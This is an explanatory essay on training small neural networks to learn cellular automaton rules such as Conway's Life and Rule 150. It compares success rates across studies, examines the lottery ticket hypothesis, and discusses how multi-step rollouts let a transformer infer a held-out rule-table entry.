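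The same problem may have affected the sigmoid. The 2020 notebook *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life* trained a 23-parameter sigmoid network on all 512 patterns, one at a time. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, some runs converged after a few hundred passes through the patterns, while others were stuck for thousands. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate converged "reliably" in about 200 passes, and faster with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. The notebook doesn't report the number of runs, so its evidence is weaker than the tables above, but it shows that a minimal sigmoid network can learn Life from random starting weights.

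The 2020 and 2026 ReLU results don't conflict. If the true success rate were 4.7%, the chance of 16 straight failures would be 46%. If it were 24%, the chance would be about 1%.

### One designed board

Bibin and Dereventsov were mainly interested in the training data. They suspected that random boards repeat common patterns too often and contain too little information about the rule's symmetry. Life's rule counts all eight neighbours equally, so the 3 by 3 filters should end up symmetrical. They therefore filled a 32 by 32 board with patterns they considered informative, then reflected it horizontally and vertically to make a 64 by 64 board on which each pattern appears in four orientations. They trained networks repeatedly on this one board and compared them with networks trained on a new random board at each iteration.

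They also trained networks to predict two steps, in two ways. One network used the same 23 parameters twice, and the other had two separate copies, with 46 parameters in all. The success rates with Adam were:

| Task | First activation | Random boards | Designed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ReLU | 24% | 25% |
| One step | Tanh | 89% | 96% |
| Two steps, shared weights | ReLU | 8% | 25% |
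| Two steps, shared weights | Tanh | 44% | 81% |
| Two steps, separate weights | ReLU | 2% | 2% |
| Two steps, separate weights | Tanh | 15% | 68% |

For one step of the game, the designed board made little difference with Adam and had mixed effects with other optimizers. With tanh, it raised the success rate of gradient descent with momentum from 60% to 95% but lowered that of the Adafactor optimizer from 92% to 69%. Successful tanh networks trained with AdamW, a close relative of Adam, also took longer to train on the designed board, averaging 8,992 passes compared with 313 on random boards.

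For two steps, training on the single designed board worked at least as well as training on 10,000 random boards with every optimizer, and usually much better. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the design, because Bibin and Dereventsov changed both the content of the board and whether it stayed the same throughout training. A fixed board removes the random variation between updates, which might help whatever the board contains. Training on one fixed random board would have shown whether the design mattered.

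The two-step results also show that more parameters don't always make learning easier. On random boards, tanh networks with shared weights succeeded almost three times as often as those with separate weights, despite having half as many parameters. Sharing weights builds in the constraint that both steps follow the same rule. The setting closest to Springer and Kenyon's, with ReLU, random boards and separate weights, succeeded in 2 of 100 runs, which is consistent with their 0 of 64.

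Bibin and Dereventsov never succeeded in training a network to predict three or more steps, whichever optimizer, starting weights or learning rate they tried. They suggest that Life's unpredictable dynamics are the cause. But three copies of a one-step network would be enough to predict three steps, and training can find that network from one-step data. Training failed when the network had to learn from a target three steps away without seeing the boards in between.

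### How much of the difficulty belongs to the rule

The studies differ in so many ways that their success rates can't simply be lined up:

| | Springer and Kenyon | Bibin and Dereventsov | Ahmed and Davis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal one-step network | 25 parameters | 23 parameters, no output layer | 25 to 34 parameters |
| Activation functions | ReLU | ReLU or tanh, then ReLU | Ten, one at a time |
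| Training boards | One million random boards | New random boards, or one designed board | New random boards |
| Usual density | Varied in a separate test | 0.38 on random boards | 0.5 |
| Optimizer | Adam | Ten, including Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Best of seven | 0.001 |
| Runs per setting | 64 | 100 | 16 or 128 |
| Steps predicted | One to five | One and two; none learned three | One |

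The success rate for minimal one-step networks ranged from 0% to 100%, even though the rule was the same in every column. Most of the difficulty Springer and Kenyon found must therefore come from combining a very small ReLU network with their training method.

The rule is simple enough for other methods to learn quickly. In *A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (2019), Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues treated each cell as a separate example, with the cell and its eight neighbours as input and the cell's next state as output, so a single step on a 30 by 30 board gives 900 examples. A program that only memorised each pattern and its result had the complete rule after 20 steps. A decision tree, which sorts patterns by a series of yes-or-no questions, needed fewer steps because it could generalise to patterns that weren't in its training data. A neural network with one hidden layer also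 learned the rule perfectly, though Lucas and colleagues don't report its size or how often it succeeded.

A network that compressed the whole board into a short list of numbers and then predicted the next board from it was much less successful. It became fairly accurate on 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 boards after 100,000 steps of training data, but its accuracy stayed low on 30 by 30 boards. This network had to learn that the rule is local, whereas the memorising program was given that information. The convolutional networks in the other studies also have locality built in, so having to learn it can't be why they find Life hard.

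*The Geometry of Logic* shows that a model can predict most boards correctly from little data when the experimenter also supplies facts about the rule. Its model, STRAT, trained on only ten 6 by 6 boards and their successors, plus shifted, rotated and reflected copies. It predicted 88.7% of 757 unseen boards perfectly, compared with 80.5% for a transformer. The copies build in the fact that direction doesn't matter in Life, which reduces the 512 patterns to 102 that differ by more than rotation or reflection. These figures are average accuracies, so they can't be compared with the share of runs that learn the rule perfectly.

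Larger networks can learn the complete rule when trained on all 512 patterns, as the logic-gate network in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* did. During training, each gate held a probability for each of the 16 possible operations on two inputs, and afterwards it kept the most likely one. The paper reports a single trained network and no success rate, so it is evidence that training can find the rule in this form, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

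Gradient descent often has trouble finding small exact networks for functions unrelated to Life, too. Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, studied the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Rule 150 is the three-input version. They worked out compact networks that compute parity for 16 to 128 inputs, but training reached these solutions only when the starting weights were already very close to the right ones. Training from ordinary random weights failed even when they fixed in advance which connections the network should use. They found the same for the fast Fourier transform, an efficient method for splitting a signal into frequencies.

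The rule itself probably accounts for some of the difficulty. Lucas and colleagues also considered a rule for generating caves, under which a cell is alive at the next step if more than four of its neighbours are alive. That rule needs only one threshold, so a single 3 by 3 filter with a suitable cut-off can compute it. Life needs two thresholds, so a minimal ReLU network has no spare if either of its two filters goes wrong.

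Measuring how much of the difficulty comes from the rule would require training the same small network in the same way on different rules. Springer and Kenyon, Bibin and Dereventsov, and Ahmed and Davis all trained their small networks on Life alone. Gilpin varied the rule, but his networks were large enough to learn all of the rules, so their success rates don't show which rules are harder. Training a minimal ReLU network on the cave rule would be a simple first test. If it also failed in most runs, the need for two thresholds could not be the main reason that minimal ReLU networks fail on Life.

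## Starting weights and the lottery ticket explanation

Springer and Kenyon trained their 64 minimal networks in parallel on the same random boards. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, so those weights must have largely determined which three learned Life. Springer and Kenyon explained this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim that a large network trains well because it contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. On this view, a minimal network usually fails because its single set of starting weights is unlikely to be a lucky one.

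### The hypothesis and its test

The hypothesis came from a puzzle about pruning, which means removing weights from a network. Researchers could remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy. But when they gave the small network that remained new random weights and trained it from scratch, it did worse. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the small network needed the same starting weights that it had as part of the large one. Their test works like this:

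1. Give a large network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune the smallest weights by fixing them at zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Retrain the small network and compare it with the large one.
6. As a control, keep the same connections, draw new random starting weights, and retrain again.

Frankle and Carbin usually went through steps 2 to 4 several times, often removing 20% of the remaining weights each time.

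One of their networks had 266,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. After they pruned it to 21% of its weights and reset those to their starting values, it reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network. A control with the same connections but different starting weights took 2.5 times as long as the reset network and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the difference must come from the starting weights. Frankle and Carbin call a subnetwork that passes this test a winning ticket.

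The lottery ticket hypothesis is only that winning tickets exist. To explain why large networks are easier to train, Frankle and Carbin added what they called an "untested conjecture" that gradient descent finds well-initialised weights, and that a large network has more subnetworks in which to find them. Springer and Kenyon's explanation of the Life results depends on both the hypothesis and the conjecture.

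### What later work changed

In larger networks, resetting the weights to their starting values often fails. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to reset them to values from early in training. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, object that a subnetwork found this way isn't a winning ticket, because it has already had some training. In those networks, some of the apparent advantage of the starting weights may come from the first training updates.

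Other researchers found subnetworks that work without trained weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%, by pruning an untrained network and giving the remaining weights in each layer the same magnitude. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) credits *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) with a general proof that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given target network. A wide enough random network should therefore already contain something close to the hand-set weights for Life. Finding a good subnetwork in a large network doesn't show that gradient descent used it.

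Zhou and colleagues also tested which feature of the starting weights matters. They found that the subnetworks trained well when the surviving weights had new random sizes but kept their original signs, and worse when the weights had new random signs. They suggested that gradient descent does not easily move a weight through zero.

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) found a different pattern 500 updates into training. Combining the we
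 sizes from that point with the original signs worked substantially better than using the original weights, while combining the signs from that point with the original sizes worked no better. Oh and colleagues attribute the failure of signs alone to normalisation layers, whose parameters depend more on size than on sign. With a training method that allows for this, they could transfer the connections and signs of a pruned, trained network to any random start and come close to full accuracy. Because those signs came from a trained network, this is evidence about what training finds, not about lucky starts.

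Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, found that most weights keep their starting sign throughout training, which would make a bad sign hard to correct. But this tendency is weaker in small models trained with a constant learning rate and small batches. Springer and Kenyon's minimal networks fit that description, with batches of eight boards, so findings about signs in large networks may not apply to these small ones.

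### Changing a lucky start

Springer and Kenyon tested how exact a lucky start has to be. They took one minimal network that had learned Life, changed its starting weights, and trained it again. They also changed its trained weights and continued training from there. For each type of change, they trained 128 networks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Flip the sign of one starting weight | About 20% failed |
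| Flip the signs of four to six starting weights | Success fell below 50% |
| Add a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to every starting weight | About 36% failed |
| Flip the sign of one trained weight | About 90% failed |

Springer and Kenyon concluded that minimal networks are very sensitive to small changes in their weights. But the altered starts were still far better than random ones. A random start succeeds about 4.7% of the time, while this one succeeded about 80% of the time after one flip and about half the time after several. It seems to lie within a whole region of good starting weights. This is good evidence that starting weights matter, although it comes from only one network.

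The signs of the weights don't seem to be especially important. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, so flipping the sign of a typical weight moves it by about 1.6. The random noise moved each weight by only 0.125 on average. Over all 25 weights, that adds up to a straight-line distance of about 0.7, less than half that of a typical flip, yet the noise caused more failures. Springer and Kenyon also don't say how often the unchanged starting weights succeed on new boards, so some of the 20% failure rate may have nothing to do with the flip.

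The 90% figure measures how well a network recovers from damage after training, which is a different question. With the hand-set weights for Life, flipping the sign of a single weight can leave the network unable to learn the rule. The middle filter computes ReLU(B − 10A), where A and B are never negative. If the weight on B changes from 1 to −1, the filter computes ReLU(−B − 10A), which is 0 for every cell. The network then makes the same prediction everywhere, and gradient descent can adjust only the output bias.

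Most flips would do less damage than that. It is unclear how large the flips were in the trained network, because Springer and Kenyon make two statements that are hard to reconcile. They say its weights were typically small, so a flip was not a large change. They also say they left out the results for noise added to the trained weights because small changes had little effect, given the size of those weights.

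Ahmed and Davis repeated both kinds of test in 2026 with several activation functions. Minimal ReLU networks succeeded too rarely to use, so Ahmed and Davis tested ReLU networks with twice as many filters. Sign flips did the most harm to minimal networks with the SiLU activation, although nearly all of these had learned Life from random starting weights. Fragility under sign flips is therefore weak evidence that learning depends on rare luck in the starting weights.

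### A rough calculation of the luck in a wider network

If learning Life depends on lucky starting weights, a wider network should succeed more often because it has more chances to start with them. Springer and Kenyon didn't calculate how much more often, but their figures allow a rough estimate, given below as a new check on their explanation.

Suppose that a minimal network succeeds with probability 0.047. A network with three times the filters has enough parts for three separate minimal networks. If each had an independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds would be

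1 − (1 − 0.047)³ ≈ 0.13.

The parts can also combine in other ways. The wider network has six 3 by 3 filters and three middle filters, and a minimal network needs two of the first kind and one of the second. There are 15 ways to choose the pair and three ways to choose the middle filter, which makes 45 combinations. If all of them had independent chances, the probability would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)⁴⁵ ≈ 0.89.

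In Springer and Kenyon's experiment, networks of this width succeeded more than half the time, which is between the two estimates.

The 45 combinations aren't independent. Each filter belongs to 15 of them, so one badly initialised filter spoils all 15. This overlap should bring the true probability below 89%. The filters also train together, and each one's updates depend on the whole network's errors. Other filters could disrupt a combination that would have succeeded alone, or correct the mistakes of one that would have failed. The network could also spread the rule over four or more filters, which the count leaves out.

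The minimal network's success rate plausibly lies between 1% and 13%. Across that range, the estimated success rate is 3% to 34% for three separate networks and 36% to almost 100% for 45 combinations. Three separate chances are therefore too few to explain the observed rate, even if the minimal network succeeds 13% of the time. If it succeeds 4.7% of the time, about 15 independent chances would be enough, so luck could plausibly account for the improvement. But the calculation can't show that luck is the cause, because any other benefit of width could produce a success rate in the same range.

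### The rival account

Extra filters might help even if none of them has lucky starting weights, by changing the course of training so that the other filters can escape from a bad start.

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, analysed a single unit that computes a × ReLU(wx) and has to learn ReLU(x). It can succeed only if a and w both start positive. If w is negative, the unit is active only when x is negative, where the right answer is 0. If a is negative, the output can never be positive. With random starting signs, training fails with probability at least 3/4.

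Gadhikar and Burkholz then gave the unit extra inputs irrelevant to the answer. If a starts positive, training can now change w from negative to positive, because the unit no longer depends on w alone to become active. Pruning can then remove the extra inputs. If training continues from the learned weights, the chance of a failure caused by bad signs falls to 1/2. If the experimenter resets the weights to their starting values, as in Frankle and Carbin's test, w becomes negative again and the unit fails. The extra inputs let training correct a bad starting sign, which is the opposite of what the lottery ticket explanation describes.

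Something similar happens in networks with more units. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained one network to imitate another of the same design. When the two had the same number of units, training often got stuck in a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights where the error is high but every small change makes it worse. This happened much less often when the network being trained had one extra unit. With two extra units, it never happened at any size they tried, up to 20 units.

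Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, offer an explanation. Splitting one unit of a stuck network into two leaves its output unchanged. They proved that, under a technical condition, the split also creates a direction in which the error falls, so the network is no longer stuck. Extra width helps by creating these directions. The common description of extra width as "smoothing" training isn't quite right, because they also proved that extra units make the error surface around the best solutions less regular.

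*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) reports on networks trained from 10,000 random starts to match a target network of 17 units. When the learning network also had 17 units, many runs ended at one of a few distinct error levels. In these runs, some units pointed the wrong way and the others had adjusted to compensate, which kept the wrong ones in place. With 19 units, most runs ended near zero error, although some kinds of local minimum can remain despite the extra units.

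These results don't rule out luck. There are 171 ways to choose 17 units out of 19, so counting combinations would also predict a large improvement. The theorems don't cover Life networks directly, because they assume that the inputs are continuous and random and that the output weights stay fixed during training.

Ahmed and Davis challenge the lottery ticket explanation in another way, because their minimal networks learned Life without a large pool of subnetworks. But their results fit a weaker version, in which the activation function determines what share of random starting weights let a network learn Life (nearly all of them, with SiLU).

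### The missing experiment

Neither Springer and Kenyon nor Ahmed and Davis ran Frankle and Carbin's test on Life, which would have meant pruning a successful wide network, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values, and retraining it.

The closest experiment used a different rule. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied sparse parity, a version of parity in which only a few inputs affect the output and the network has to discover which. Rule 150 would be a sparse parity task if the network saw the whole row and had to find the three cells that determine the output.

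Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 units on a task with 50 inputs, five of them relevant. Each unit started with connections to two random inputs. After training, the researchers kept the five units with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights, and retrained them alone. These units learned quickly, while most groups of five units with new random weights did not.

Width helps here because a wider network is more likely to start with a unit connected to two relevant inputs. Only 10 of the 1,225 possible pairs contain only relevant inputs. At least one unit starts with such a pair in about 56% of networks with 100 units, but in only 4% of networks with five. This strongly supports the lottery ticket explanation on this task, but the unusual starting connections make luck especially important. Life networks, by contrast, start with every cell in the neighbourhood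 connected.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, pruned small networks that had learned logical formulas. In one example, the full network was 97.8% accurate. When they kept only the largest quarter of the weights in its main layer and reset them to their starting values, accuracy was 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% after. Yet the retrained network often used different units for the same part of the formula, so the useful starting point was a set of compatible possibilities rather than a single unit with a fixed job. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) also resets pruned networks, on arithmetic with remainders, to study why some networks generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

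A similar experiment on Life would be cheap. The experimenter would train several hundred networks with three times the minimal number of filters and save their starting weights. From each successful network, they would keep the two 3 by 3 filters and the one middle filter that contribute most after training, reset them, and retrain them on new boards. What remains has exactly the minimal design, so the control with new random weights is just an ordinary minimal network. A further test would take minimal starts that are known to fail and add random filters to them:

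| Test | Lottery ticket explanation | Rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the surviving filters and retrain them alone | Success well above 4.7% | Success close to 4.7% |
| Give the same filters new random weights | Success close to 4.7% | Success close to 4.7% |
| Add random filters to a minimal start that fails alone | The new filters usually carry out the rule | The original filters often carry out the rule |

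The experimenter should choose the three filters based on the trained weights rather than try all 45 combinations. With a 4.7% chance of success for each combination, about two would succeed by chance. Before the reset, the experimenter should also check that the chosen filters can still carry out Life, perhaps after a little more training. If they can't, the wide network has probably spread the rule over more filters, and a failure after the reset wouldn't show whether their starting weights were lucky.

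## Learning a rule when part of it is never shown

The networks trained on Life often failed even though they saw every line of the rule table. Gilpin points out another limit, which applies regardless of width or luck. An arbitrary rule can send any pattern to any output, so a network has no way to predict the output for a pattern it hasn't seen. He therefore trained on batches of 500 boards of 10 by 10 cells, which were large enough to contain all 512 patterns. He notes that a network trained mostly on one type of automaton could be an exception, because it might apply expectations from that type to an unseen pattern.

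If h lines of a two-state rule table are missing, 2^h tables fit the remaining lines. *An evolutionary approach to the identification of Cellular Automata* (Bołt, Baetens and De Baets, 2015) defines identifying a rule as finding the rules that fit a set of observations. Further observations can only remove candidates. When noise or gaps leave several candidates, the survey *Cellular Automata* (2026) suggests preferring those with small neighbourhoods, but the data may not support that preference.

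Gilpin's argument holds for single steps. A longer rollout can settle a missing line even if the observer never sees that line's output.

### How a later row exposes a missing line

Suppose that an observer knows all of Rule 150 except the output for 111, which is 1. The only other candidate is Rule 22, under which 111 produces 0. On a ring of eight cells, the two rules give:

| | Rule 150 | Rule 22 |
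|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| After one step | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After two steps | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 |

After one step, the rows differ only in the fourth cell, which the observer can't see. After two steps, they differ in the third, fourth and fifth cells. In the correct rollout, none of those three cells came from the pattern 111 in the previous row, so the observer can see all three and rule out Rule 22.

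Gradient descent can use the same evidence. Let q be the probability a model assigns to a 1 after 111, and suppose the model passes q on to the next step as the state of the fourth cell. The model then averages over the two possible states and predicts a 1 in the third, fourth and fifth cells with probabilities 1 − q, q and 1 − q. The correct states are 0, 1 and 0. All three predictions improve as q rises, so training pushes q towards 1.

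This works only if q stays a fraction. If the model rounds q before passing it on, 0.3 and 0.4 both become 0, the later predictions don't change, and the gradient is zero.

Rule 150 suits this method especially well because changing any one cell changes the next state of all three cells that have it in their neighbourhood. Under a rule that contains an "or", a mistake in one cell may not change the next state, because the other cells in the neighbourhood can be enough to determine it.

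### Recovering a rule from rows with gaps between them

An observer may also miss whole rows. Bołt and colleagues recorded rollouts with unknown gaps of up to ten steps between rows, then erased individual cells at random. They searched for the rule with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best-fitting tables in a population of candidates. The search always found Rule 180 until they had erased nearly 80% of the cells. For Rule 150, it mostly failed once they had erased about a third, and some runs failed with almost nothing erased. Those failures on nearly complete records probably come from the search rather than from missing data, since such records should narrow the candidates down.

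Elser (2021), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, used a different kind of search. His method receives one starting row and the row t steps later, and has to recover both the rule table and all the rows in between. He treats this as a constraint problem. Every cell at every step gets its own copy of the rule table and its own copies of its neighbours' states, and the method has to satisfy two sets of constraints:

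- **Each cell obeys its own table.** A cell's state must match the line of its private table for its private copies of the neighbours. Cells share no variables here, so the nearest solution is easy to compute one cell at a time.
- **All the copies agree.** Every cell must have the same table, and every copy of a state must match the original. The nearest solution is simply the average of the copies.

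Either set of constraints is easy to satisfy alone. To satisfy both, the algorithm starts from random numbers and finds the nearest point that satisfies the first set. It continues the same distance beyond that point, finds the nearest point from there that satisfies the second set, and shifts its current numbers by a fraction of the difference between the two points. It repeats these steps, and when the difference is zero, it has found a rule and a history that fit the data. The difference fluctuates for a long time and then drops abruptly, unlike the error in gradient descent, which falls steadily.

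On a ring of 30 cells, all 100 runs recovered Rule 30 at every gap from two to eight steps, as did all runs for Rule 110. For Rule 30, the average number of iterations rose from 870 to 2 million over that range. A computer could try all 256 elementary rules far faster than that, so Elser also drew a random rule with a six-cell neighbourhood, one of 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) possible rules.

His starting row of 200 cells contained only 63 of the 64 patterns, so a single step would have left one line of the rule undetermined, as Gilpin's argument implies. With a gap of two steps, the method found three rules that fitted the data. With a gap of three, all 20 runs ended at the true rule, after an average of 28 million iterations. A longer gap adds unknown rows but also constrains the rule more, and here the second effect was larger.

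Elser's method also recovered Life from a single pair of boards up to five steps apart, in all 20 runs at each gap. He made the task much easier by supplying the two thresholds and requiring the same rule at every step, a constraint that Springer and Kenyon's networks did not have. With the thresholds given, the method only had to find which of the nine cells each one counts, which leaves 2^18 possibilities instead of 2^512.

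Elser and Lal later dropped the assumption that the rule is the same at every cell (*Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, 2026). They trained fully connected networks on Rule 30 with rings of 16 cells, so the networks had to learn which cells were neighbours. For one step of the rule, about 96 random rows were enough for their constraint method, and also for gradient descent once they added a penalty that favours networks with few large weights. When the data were two steps apart, gradient descent struggled to fit even the training rows.

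### A transformer with a held-out entry

Gray tested whether an ordinary transformer trained by gradient descent can recover a held-out entry, a line of the rule table whose output is never shown directly in training. The transformer had two layers with four attention heads each, and represented each cell by 64 numbers. Gray trained it on 20,000 four-step rollouts on rings of 101 cells. He excluded from the training error the next state of any cell that had the held-out pattern, at all four steps.

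The transformer received only the starting row. It predicted the next row as probabilities, used those probabilities as input for the next step, and continued through the fourth step. Gray calls this soft unrolling. Gradients flow back through all four steps, as in the calculation with q. In hard unrolling, the transformer rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before using it as input.

Rule 150 makes a good test because similar patterns always have different outputs. Changing one cell changes whether the number of 1s is odd. If 111 is the held-out pattern, the other seven are:

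| Cells that differ from 111 | Patterns | Output | Correct output for 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 110, 101, 011 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 100, 010, 001 | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 000 | 0 | 1 |

A nearest-neighbour method predicts the most common output among the closest known patterns. With one or three neighbours, all the votes are for 0. With five, the vote is three to two for 0, and with all seven it is four to three. Giving closer patterns more weight doesn't help, because the three at distance one then count for at least as much as the three at distance two, and 000 adds another vote for 0. The same happens whichever pattern is missing. Gray proves similar results for decision trees, random forests and several standard methods that predict from weighted similarity.

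Neural networks may have their own reasons to get this entry wrong. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies what models predict on a part of the input space that training leaves out. Its central idea is the minimum-degree interpolator, the simplest polynomial that fits all the examples, where "simplest" means that it multiplies as few inputs together as possible. If 0 is written as −1 and 1 as +1, Rule 150 is the product L × C × R. When 111 is missing, a polynomial with only pairs of inputs fits the other seven patterns exactly:

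−(1 + L + C + R + LC + LR + CR)

For 111, it gives −7, when the correct value is +1. A network that prefers low degree would therefore be confidently wrong.

Researchers have proved that this preference exists for random feature models, networks in which only the last layer learns. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that it can disappear when inputs take more than two values, including in transformers. It remains a concern for two-state rules. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) tests transformers on several tasks of this type. One of them, which is close to Gray's problem, adds up products of three neighbouring bits and leaves out a single pattern of the first three.

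### How often the transformer recovered the entry

Gray counted a run as successful if the transformer was right on at least 70% of the cells with a held-out pattern. Besides Rule 150, he used two other elementary rules and two rules with five-cell neighbourhoods, which he called Rule D and Rule G. Their tables have 32 lines, and he held out eight of them at once:

| Rule | Lines held out | Training | Successful runs |
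|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150 | 1 of 8 | Soft, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, six patterns only | 1 of 8 | Soft, 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Rule 30 | 1 of 8 | Soft, 50 passes | 41 of 80 |
| Rule 30 | 1 of 8 | Hard, 50 passes | 16 of 80 |
| Rule 106 | 1 of 8 | Soft, 50 passes | 55 of 80 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Soft, 50 passes | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Hard | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | One step only | 0 of 10 |
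| Rule G | 8 of 32 | Soft, 50 passes | 10 of 10 |

A held-out entry in Rule 150 has only two possible values, so networks that guessed at random would get it right about half the time. Eight successes in 80 is far below that. After 50 passes, the average accuracy on held-out cells was 10.6%, so most networks had settled on the wrong value, as expected from both the similarity argument and the low-degree argument. With longer training, most of these networks switched to the correct value.

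The 47 successes in 60 longer runs all came from the six patterns that had failed every time before. All ten runs succeeded for four of these patterns, while three succeeded for 000 and four for 111. The eight early successes were for the other two patterns, 010 and 101, with four out of ten each, and Gray did not run those two again. The 78% success rate therefore applies to the six patterns under longer training, not to the whole table.

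Gray attributes the failures on 000 and 111 to networks that found a "consistent alternative rule". That rule can't be an ordinary rule table, since Rule 22 makes visible mistakes by the second step. But with soft unrolling, the training error doesn't fix the number that the transformer produces at a held-out cell. The transformer could produce 0.3, which counts as a 0, and learn to treat 0.3 as a 1 at the next step. Every visible cell would then be right, but the held-out entry would still be wrong. The raw probabilities in the failed runs would show whether this happened.

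With Rule D, average accuracy on held-out cells was 96.7% under soft unrolling, 65.5% under hard unrolling and 63.1% with one step. A network would score 62.5% by always giving the more common output, so multi-step training did little for Rule D once the predictions were rounded. Rule 30 is a partial exception, which suggests that soft predictions help a great deal but aren't strictly necessary. Gray trained it with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, and 16 of 80 runs succeeded. Ten of those were for patterns on which a vote of the three nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

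### Whether the data determine the entry

Gray also checked that the data contained enough evidence to infer the held-out part of the rule. Under Rule 150, a cell's state is the sum of three cells in the previous row, in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so each visible cell gives an equation. About one cell in eight has the held-out pattern, so a row of 101 cells has 12.5 unknown states on average. With one step, no equations involve the unknown states, and the solver could identify none of them. With two steps, there are about 31 equations, and the solver recovered every unknown state in every sample. It did so without using the fact that all the unknown states come from the same line of the rule table, so the data contained considerably more evidence than the transformer needed.

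Gray explains the differences between rules by the number of visible lines, which is 24 for Rule D and seven for the elementary rules, but that can't be the whole explanation. Rules 30, 106 and 150 all have seven visible lines, yet after 50 passes, runs for Rules 30 and 106 succeeded five to seven times as often as those for Rule 150. Success also depended on which pattern was hidden. With Rule 30, all ten runs recovered the pattern 110, for which the three nearest neighbours give the wrong answer, but none recovered 100.

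All ten runs succeeded with 14 of Rule D's 32 lines held out, but none did with 16 held out. For Rule G, training still succeeded with 24 lines held out. It is unclear whether the Rule D data no longer determine the full table when 16 lines are missing, or whether they do and training fails to find it. A computer could settle this by trying all 2^16 = 65,536 ways of filling in the missing lines and counting how many fit the visible cells.

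The timing of the network's improvement on held-out cells fits Gray's account of indirect evidence. With Rule 150, accuracy on these cells stayed near zero until accuracy on visible cells passed about 85%, and then rose sharply. A wrong value at a held-out cell can be detected only through the errors it causes in later cells, and these are hard to pick out while the network is still making many other errors there.

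### What kind of learning this is

Gray presents the experiment as proof that transformers can do more than interpolate, that is, predict a new case from its similarity to known ones. His proofs rule out predictors that are given only the seven visible lines and compare patterns with one another. But the transformer was also given three further rows in which a wrong entry caused visible errors. Gilpin's limit still holds, because it concerns networks that are shown only single steps, and Gray's one-step runs with Rule D never succeeded.

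He tried to make the comparison fairer by training a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the same rollouts. It was perfect on the visible patterns and right on less than 1% of the held-out ones. But the forest predicted each later cell directly from the starting row. It did not have to apply one function four times, so an error at the first step did not affect its later predictions.

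The model with a single unknown number q, by contrast, has to reuse its own predictions, and it would learn the entry almost at once without attention or hidden layers. Learning the entry seems to depend on applying the same function repeatedly, with a gradient that passes through every step. A one-dimensional convolutional network reached 100% in Gray's tests.

Besides inferring the held-out entry, the transformer had to learn from the visible cells which cells matter and that the rule is the same at every position. It then had to apply the inferred entry all around the ring. This shows that it can infer a missing part of a rule from constraints, which is a narrower result than learning a rule from no evidence.

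In Gray's second, similar experiment, a transformer received five whole numbers linked by a chain of two operations, such as "exclusive or" and a shift of the binary digits, and had to write out the calculation. Training left out one of the 49 pairs of operations. Averaged over all 49 choices of missing pair, the transformer's accuracy on that pair was 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity-based method. But each operation still appeared in other pairs, so the training examples provided nearly complete evidence, and the transformer used only part of it. In the seven cases for which Gray gives detailed results, a program that first worked out each operation's table from the training examples and then tried every pair was right at least 99% of the time. The transformer's highest average in any of these cases was 73.2%.

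### Evidence from inside the successful networks

Gray examined two of the Rule 150 transformers that had recovered the entry perfectly. He fitted a polynomial in L, C and R to each and reported zero error, with large coefficients on the products of inputs, from −25.3 to 46.1. He describes this as extracting a circuit that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1.

The zero error was guaranteed, because a full polynomial in three two-state inputs can fit any of the 256 elementary rules exactly. It has eight coefficients (a constant, three single terms, three pairs and one triple), and there are only eight input patterns to match. The appendix lists these coefficients for each model. They describe how the output depends on the three input cells and do not refer to the model's weights or internal units.

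The sizes of the coefficients do match the rule. With states written as 0 and 1, Rule 150 is

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

so the triple term should be about twice as large as each pair term and have the opposite sign, which is roughly what Gray found. But that only restates that the network gives the right outputs. Gray himself, citing Méloux and colleagues, limits his claim to the function and does not say that the circuit is unique.

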